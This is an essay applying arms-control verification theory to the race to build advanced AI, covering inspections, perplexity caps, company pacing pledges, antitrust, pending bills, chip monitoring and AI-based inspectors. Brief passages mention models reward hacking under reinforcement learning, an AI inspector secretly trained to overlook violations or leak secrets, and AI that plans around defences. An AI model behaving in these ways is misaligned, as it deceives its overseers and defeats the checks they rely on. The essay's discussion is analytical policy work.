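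Suppose a state would gain 10 by arming in secret and lose 30 if its rival caught it. The state would lose on average by cheating once the chance of detection is above 25 per cent. Suppose also that the rival would lose 6 by attacking, but that inspections reveal secrets that would help it attack, improving its result by 2 for every 10 percentage points of detection. The rival then has a reason to attack once the chance of detection is above 30 per cent. Inspections that catch cheating between 25 and 30 per cent of the time would deter both cheating and attack. But if the secrets were worth 3 instead of 2, the rival would have a reason to attack above 20 per cent, so no level of inspection would deter both.

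Satellites can get around the problem. If the rival could detect cheating from space 25 per cent of the time, nobody would have to let inspectors in. Coe and Vaynman use this to explain why talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964 but SALT I succeeded in 1972, after satellites had improved.

They find the same pattern between the world wars. The great powers limited large warships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to spot. They failed to limit armies and aircraft because civilians could quickly become soldiers and civilian factories could make bombers. Inspectors could have checked, but Britain feared they would discover how few weapons it had, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". France might then have stopped trusting Britain's promise to protect it.

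Saddam Hussein had suspended Iraq's nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but he continued to obstruct inspectors. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents on earlier inspection teams. The most disputed sites included his palaces and the office that protected him. American officials took his resistance as evidence that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

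Coe and Vaynman think that full inspections would have prevented the war. That is hard to know, because a government that wanted Saddam gone might have found another reason to invade. Saddam had good reason to fear inspections even though he had no banned weapons to hide, so refusing to admit inspectors is weaker evidence of cheating than it seems.

Negotiators can sometimes design inspections that reveal less. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" to check a ban on intermediate-range missiles, which were small and mobile enough to evade satellites. It later realised it couldn't accept such inspections of its own factories. The 1987 treaty allowed more limited inspections, including a sensor at one Soviet factory that could detect whether a missile leaving it was of a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Soviet leaders had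 also concluded that inspections were more likely to expose their army's incompetence than its secrets.

A neutral inspector who reported only whether a state was complying could also help, but each side would have to trust that the other had not recruited spies on the inspector's staff. Weisiger notes in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that small arsenals are especially hard to inspect safely. If inspections revealed where 20 missiles were, a country with 400 would still have 380 hidden, while a country with 25 would have only 5.

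The trade-off also helps explain why the United States rejected a plan for inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001, after years of negotiations. It argued that inspections would endanger military and commercial secrets and still fail to catch a determined cheat, since the equipment used to make a vaccine can also produce a weapon.

### Why some limits last

The trade-off explains why states fail to make agreements better than it explains why agreements end. Inspections under New START worked for years without exposing either side to attack. The treaty ended after relations had collapsed over Ukraine, while American officials were complaining that it left out Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons and China's growing arsenal. China refused to join talks until Russia and the United States had made cuts. Those two countries can't stop a third from building missiles, whereas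 the groups Ostrom studied could keep outsiders off their pastures.

Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), argues that domestic political uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible, according to a summary by the New Books Network. If so, governments may have only short periods in which to reach an agreement that was already technically possible.

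Detecting a violation also achieves little if nobody responds. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that the United States is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect negotiations, and so keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles partly supports this. The United States publicly accused Russia of breaking it in 2014 but didn't withdraw until 2019. Withdrawing was also a poor punishment, since it freed Russia to build the missiles openly. Members of the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, could keep their own limits and still restrict trade with a country that stayed out.

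An agreement also needs less monitoring when a small violation would achieve little. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of 100 nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a complete ban, because a few hidden weapons would change the balance of power much less under the limit. In 1972 the superpowers could tolerate some uncertainty because each already had enough missiles to destroy the other. A factory that secretly makes CFCs does gradual damage, which other countries have years to notice and stop. A secret stock of smallpox, by contrast, could give its owner a large advantage before anyone else knew it existed.

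Three treaties are too few to show which of these conditions matters most, especially since almost all of them favoured the ozone agreement. But the naval treaties between the wars suggest that having time to respond helps even when an agreement fails. Japan abandoned the treaty limits in the 1930s, and good monitoring could not prevent this. Because battleships took years to build, Japan's rivals could at least start building their own before the new Japanese ships were ready.

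## Whether the competition to build AI can be restrained

Battleships took years to build, but an AI company can finish a new model in months, so an agreement to limit AI would have to expose cheating much sooner than the naval treaties did. By late 2026 AI companies and members of Congress had proposed limits that would change different incentives and could fail in different ways.

### A yardstick for the companies

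On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI developers should compare their models by a shared measure, perplexity, and use it to set common safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that gives a probability of one half to each piece of text that actually comes next has a perplexity of 2. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called loss, and OpenAI's published scores appear to be losses. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and that the company's latest models score below 0.8.

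Under the proposal, companies would promise not to cross certain limits until they understood their models better and had better tools for monitoring them. They would also agree on common tests and check one another's safety claims. This could help in a stag hunt, where a company is willing to wait if it can see that its rivals are waiting too.

But perplexity measures how capable a model is, not how careful its developer is. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams that learn they are close to one another in capability often take more risks. Pachocki accepts that the scores show OpenAI's competitors more clearly where it stands, but thinks the need for shared safety measures outweighs this. He may be right if limits follow. If they don't, companies could use the scores to judge how little caution they can take without falling behind.

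On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, which could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But Altman and Brockman do not say where that threshold should be, who would check that companies respected it or what would happen to a company that didn't.

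In a commentary that shares the post's title, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the post a fancy way of saying there are no limits. This fairly describes the post's immediate effect, since no company has to do anything differently. A limit that can rise could still be useful, but only if someone other than the company that wants to exceed it decides when to raise it.

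Suppose five companies independently judge whether their safeguards are good enough, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that they are. The chance that at least one goes ahead too soon is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. The others would then be back in a race. Bostrom and two colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. It arises even if every company is sincere, and it gets worse as more companies reach the point of making this decision.

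### What a limit on perplexity would miss

Perplexity measures a model after pre-training, when it has learned to predict text but has not yet gone through reinforcement learning, which can make it much more capable. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models with roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's perplexity scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the newer model was far more capable. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss in 2023 would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

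Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how fast capability rises when perplexity stays the same, using models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52 per cent as fast as it did among the best downloadable models overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent. If the leading companies' models behaved the same way, a cap on perplexity could at most about halve the speed of progress, so that a year's worth would take about 23 months. The slowdown would probably be smaller, because companies that could no longer improve pre-training would put more money and talent into everything else. Ivanov is unsure whether the estimate applies to the leading companies at all.

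Anthropic's chief science officer raised a similar objection on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published his company's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It misses much of what makes models capable, it is easy to game, and limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. That shift could be dangerous, because reinforcement learning rewards a model for high scores, which it may learn to get in ways its developers did not intend. A cap might therefore slow progress but make it harder to control.

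Scores are also hard to compare between companies. Their models split text into different pieces and learn from different data, so two equally good models can have different scores. Mowshowitz thinks this matters less at first, since outsiders can still learn a lot from how one company's scores change over time. Those changes would be enough to reveal a sudden acceleration, but not to enforce a common limit.

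Other measures relate more directly to the danger that most worries the companies, which is AI improving itself without effective human oversight. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tracks how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. A rule based on these measures could require that oversight keep up with automation. But the numbers come from inside a company, so inspectors would need much more access than they need to test a finished model.

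### What a company will give up alone

Hours before OpenAI's post, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out principles for legislation and some steps Anthropic would take without waiting for it. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it in research to improve future models. Anthropic also postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Amodei said the main reasons were to better secure the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and to improve its alignment.

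The mathematician Olle Häggström had earlier compared the AI industry to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he thinks Amodei is offering to slow down to 85, when the only safe thing to do is stop. Häggström supposes that once AI is improving itself, it might take six more generations of models to reach an extreme level of capability. A 14-day wait for each generation would then add only 84 days in total.

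Parekh (2026) reports in *AI*, however, that Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days under a law that binds everyone. Six such waits would add 12 to 18 months. The race models predict this difference, because a company loses ground by waiting alone but not by waiting along with its rivals. But we would see the same difference if a company wanted credit for supporting a strict rule that it didn't expect to face. Curi and colleagues report that New York Assemblymember Alex Bores pointed to technology companies' long history of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. What Anthropic's lobbyists ask for when Congress takes up a bill will therefore be better evidence than the essay.

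The White House has so far preferred promises to rules. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Donald Trump called "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that the accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Amodei called the accord only a start, and David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Auditors could find that a company had been careless, but the accord doesn't protect rivals that hold back while that company carries on.

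Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic was in the lead when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. A slowdown tends to suit whoever is ahead, because it gives the others less chance to catch up. This is a good reason not to let the leading company write the rules, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

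### Whether rivals may agree to wait

An agreement to wait might also be illegal. American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint decision to delay a product could be one. Making the agreement for the sake of safety may not make it legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned its members from competitive bidding on the grounds that low-priced engineering was dangerous. The Court reasoned that the law presumes competition benefits the public, even where safety is concerned.

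The law is cautious for good reason. Suppose two companies each plan to spend $10 billion on a new model to win customers from the other, but expect their market shares to stay the same. If they agree to skip a generation, each saves $10 billion and their customers go without a better product. From outside, this looks just like an agreement to spend more time on safety, and the companies could describe it as one.

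*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and argues that companies can hold safety talks under a suitable structure in the meantime. Sharing safety test results is much less like running a cartel than agreeing on release dates is, but release dates are what the companies are racing over. Kaplan describes companies adopting limits individually, which may be safer legally because antitrust law is aimed at agreements. But without an agreement, a company can drop its limit whenever it likes. A government could solve both problems by approving a specific limit, watching how the companies used the time, and ending the exemption if prices rose without any gain in safety.

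### How a law changes the choice

In the prisoner's dilemma between two AI companies, each would support a law that made both test longer, because that would raise its payoff from 2 to 3. An effective law rules out the outcome each company fears most, in which it tests longer and its rival does not. The companies therefore don't have to trust each other, but they do have to trust the government to catch anyone who breaks the law.

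Three proposals were before members of Congress on 4 December 2026, and none had become law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stricter state laws. They differ in how much they would restrict a company before anything had gone wrong:

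| Proposal | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for unintended harm to others, and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

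Schiff's bill would do most to remove the reward for launching first, since a company could not gain customers by releasing a model before it had approval. But companies could still use an unapproved model internally to help build the next one. The SAFE AI Act's limits on the growth of capabilities could restrain that part of the race, and Amodei's proposed waiting period has the same aim. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the waiting period among five principles, along with risk assessments, audits, evaluators with the same access as employees, and a more general slowing of frontier development.

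Liability makes a developer pay for harm that would otherwise fall on others. Suppose an early release would earn a company $10 billion but add a 1 per cent chance of $2 trillion in damage. The expected damage to society is $20 billion, twice the company's gain, so a company that had to pay for all of it would wait. But a company worth $500 billion can't pay more than that, so its expected bill is only $5 billion and it does better by releasing. Liability therefore works well for moderate harm but poorly for catastrophes, unless the law also requires insurance or lets a regulator step in beforehand.

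A law can also take effect too late. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not begin until mid-2028. Lorica reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training methods could come as early as 2027. The bills also need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that when Trump presented the accord, his vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

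### What governments could check

Even if an American law restrained American companies, they would still have to compete with Chinese ones. The American and Chinese governments have agreed on a channel for AI incidents and on keeping people involved in military decisions, but not on any limit to what either may build. Altman told the United Nations Security Council in September that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI. The UN General Assembly had already created a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments in 2025. The panel and the dialogue can give governments a common account of the risks, but neither can inspect a data centre or order anyone to stop building AI.

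A limit agreed between states would change the same incentive as a domestic law, but no higher government could enforce it. Each state would have to check the other's compliance itself. AI is in some respects easier to monitor than biological weapons, because the largest models need huge numbers of specialised chips. A few companies make nearly all the best chips, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Governments could register new chips as they left the factory and count them again later. Registering chips that companies have already bought is harder, and registering those that China is learning to make would require its cooperation.

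Satellites can spot a large data centre under construction, along with its power lines and cooling equipment, but they can't show what the chips inside are doing. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally save a record of the model they are working on. Developers would keep a log of each training run, and inspectors could repeat small parts of the run to check the log.

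Inspectors could check for forbidden training runs by examining a random sample of chips. Suppose a country has declared a million chips and secretly uses 10,000 of them in a forbidden run. Inspectors who examined 300 chips chosen at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one of the 10,000. But they would have no chance if the country had never declared those chips, so checking training runs depends on an accurate count of the chips.

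Some undeclared chips might be tolerable. If a training run takes three months with all of a country's chips, it takes five years with 5 per cent of them, which leaves time for others to notice. But training methods also improve, and if they became twice as efficient every year, the hidden run would take only a little over two years. An agreement would have to tighten its limits as methods improved, and governments would have to agree on how fast the methods were improving.

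Reinforcement learning makes verification harder too. A model spends much of that stage producing answers, as it does for paying customers, so inspectors might struggle to tell training from ordinary use. A limit on pre-training would add to this problem if it pushed developers towards reinforcement learning, as Kaplan fears. A government could also cheat on a perplexity test by presenting a weaker model than its best one. Nobody has tried to verify a limit of this kind between hostile states.

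### Inspectors that can keep a secret

AI might make some agreements easier to check. Inspections are dangerous when they reveal a country's secrets, but an AI inspector could in principle examine a data centre, report only whether it had found a violation, and then have its memory erased. In the earlier example of the trade-off between transparency and security, no agreement was possible when the secrets were most valuable. Deterring cheating took a 25 per cent chance of detection, but inspections that gave more than a 20 per cent chance would reveal enough for the rival to attack. If an AI inspector leaked half as much, the rival would not attack until the chance of detection passed 40 per cent, so any level between 25 and 40 per cent would deter both cheating and attack.

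Each side would still have to trust the inspector. Whoever trained it could have taught it to overlook certain violations or send secrets back to them, and current methods can't reliably rule out such hidden behaviour in a model. The two governments could each supply an inspector and require both to approve a site, but then either could block a rival that was complying by having its own inspector falsely report a violation. Some chips can already sign a statement of which software they are running, which could help show that an inspector is the one both sides agreed on. But researchers with physical access to machines have broken such protections, and a government would have physical access to its own data centres.

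A more ambitious idea is to use software to make promises that nobody can break. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before it chooses. The two AI companies could each hand their decision to a program that waits if the other program is identical to it and releases early otherwise. If both companies submit this program, both wait and get 3. A company that submits anything else makes its rival release early and gets at most 2, so neither has a reason to switch. This sustains cooperation in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, which ordinary promises cannot do.

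The result is only theoretical for AI companies, because a company is not a program and its executives could override whatever they had submitted. AI systems that negotiated on behalf of companies or states would be closer to Tennenholtz's players, but being able to read a large model's weights does not mean being able to predict what it will do. Someone would also have to check that the program is the one making the decision, which brings back the problem of inspections. For the next few years, AI seems more likely to help by searching satellite images and training logs than by making unbreakable promises.

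### Ending the race by winning it

One company, state or coalition might also end the competition by getting so far ahead that nobody could challenge it. A developer with no close rivals can take its time, and a dominant state could forbid others from building dangerous systems. Assadi lists a world government among the things that would let people choose their future at all.

Amodei described a version of this in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, advance quickly and deny its adversaries what they needed to keep up. It would then offer to share the benefits of AI with more and more countries in return for their support. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he is much more cautious about speed, but still warns that authoritarian powers may end up controlling AI if responsible developers simply do not build it.

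But nobody can become dominant without first winning a race. Until then, the plan raises the stakes for rivals, who would expect a loss to be permanent. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, this increases enmity and makes every team less careful. In Fearon's terms, it also creates a commitment problem, which gives the other states a reason to attack before they fall behind.

A lead does not end a race on its own, either. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and the Soviet Union built one anyway. To stop it, the United States would have had to use its advantage, perhaps by starting another war. A leader in AI might have less violent ways to stop a rival, such as disabling its computers, but it would still have to be willing to use them against a country with nuclear weapons.

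If the plan succeeded, the winner might be or become a tyrant, with no rivals to learn from or fear. OpenAI argues for a balance of power in which no single actor or small group can dominate, and says no company or oligopoly should control the economy. These are good principles, though OpenAI would probably belong to any such oligopoly.

Whether dominance is worth these dangers depends partly on how long the rivalry would otherwise last. Suppose rivalry creates a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year. Suppose also that a dominant power would end this risk but has a 20 per cent chance of becoming a permanent tyranny, and that tyranny would be as bad as catastrophe. Over 50 years of rivalry the chance of catastrophe is about 39 per cent, so dominance looks better. If the rivals could make a reliable agreement within ten years, the chance of catastrophe before then would be under 10 per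 cent, and dominance would look worse. Those who favour dominance are therefore usually pessimistic about agreements. But seeking dominance could itself prevent an agreement, because few states will negotiate limits with a rival that is openly trying to escape them.

### The case for not slowing down

Others think restraint would do more harm than good. AI may cure diseases, and if it is delayed, people will die waiting for the cures. Bostrom, who did much to draw attention to the dangers of superintelligence, argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that for people alive today, developing it is more like risky surgery for a fatal condition than like Russian roulette, because without it they will all eventually die.

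About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.7 per cent of the population. If superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths from the day it arrived, a year's delay would be worthwhile only if it lowered the chance that AI kills everyone by more than 0.7 percentage points. That assumption is extremely optimistic about AI. If superintelligence would prevent only one death in ten, the threshold would fall to 0.07 points. The calculation also leaves out everyone who might live later, and including them makes a strong case for patience. The argument therefore counts against a long delay that achieves little, but it isn't a reason to hurry if the risk is large and a year's work could reduce it noticeably.

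A pause might also lead to a sudden jump in the scale of training when it ends. Suppose the computing power available for training doubles every six months, and companies stop training larger models for two years but keep buying chips. After the pause, they could immediately use 16 times as much computing power, without having learned from the steps in between. This is a reason to limit chips as well as training, or to slow training rather than stop it. Kaplan's concern about gaming a limit is similar, since Lorica notes that companies could use a period of restraint to find better ways to train models.

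Another reason not to stop is the risk of losing to a rival that doesn't, which is the Trump administration's main argument. It is a strong argument against stopping alone, but a much weaker one against an agreement that both sides can verify. It also holds only if whoever builds a powerful system first can control it, which many researchers at the AI companies doubt.

### Preparing for harm instead

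Some sceptics of restraint would focus instead on withstanding harm. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how people and organisations change than on what the models can do. They take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, without assuming that this will produce superintelligence. They want to reform institutions, and describe societal resilience as the most neglected defence against the risks of AI.

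Resilience includes fixing software before attackers can exploit it, keeping hospitals running when their computers fail, and detecting new diseases early. Its advantage over a treaty is that a country can build it without anyone else's agreement and will benefit even if its rivals cheat. OpenAI says the future will be safer if power is widely distributed and more of the world can help build resilience.

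But spreading powerful AI widely also gives it to more people who might misuse it. If a million people have a tool that could cause a disaster and each has a one in a million chance of using it that way, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63 per cent. Resilience would have to keep up as such tools spread. Kapoor and colleagues' view is most reassuring if organisations adopt AI slowly, because defenders then have time to prepare. But attackers need fewer approvals, so some of them may adopt AI much faster.

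Protection can also weaken the case for restraint. In the race game that people played for money, the prospect of a setback was one reason to choose Safe. At a maximum risk of 60 per cent, the game was a stag hunt, so two players who trusted each other would both choose Safe and face no risk. If better protection halved the maximum risk to 30 per cent, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma. Each player would do better by choosing Unsafe, whatever the other did, and each winner would face a 30 per cent risk. The players hardly responded to the size of the risk, so this may matter less in practice than in theory. Governments could also avoid the problem by limiting dangerous development while they prepared for harm.

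Resilience protects least against an AI that can plan around the defences, since it could look for whatever people had failed to protect. This weakness is less serious than it seems if Kapoor and colleagues are right that automated research need not lead to such an AI. If they are wrong, people would need to have slowed its development beforehand, because the damage might be impossible to repair.
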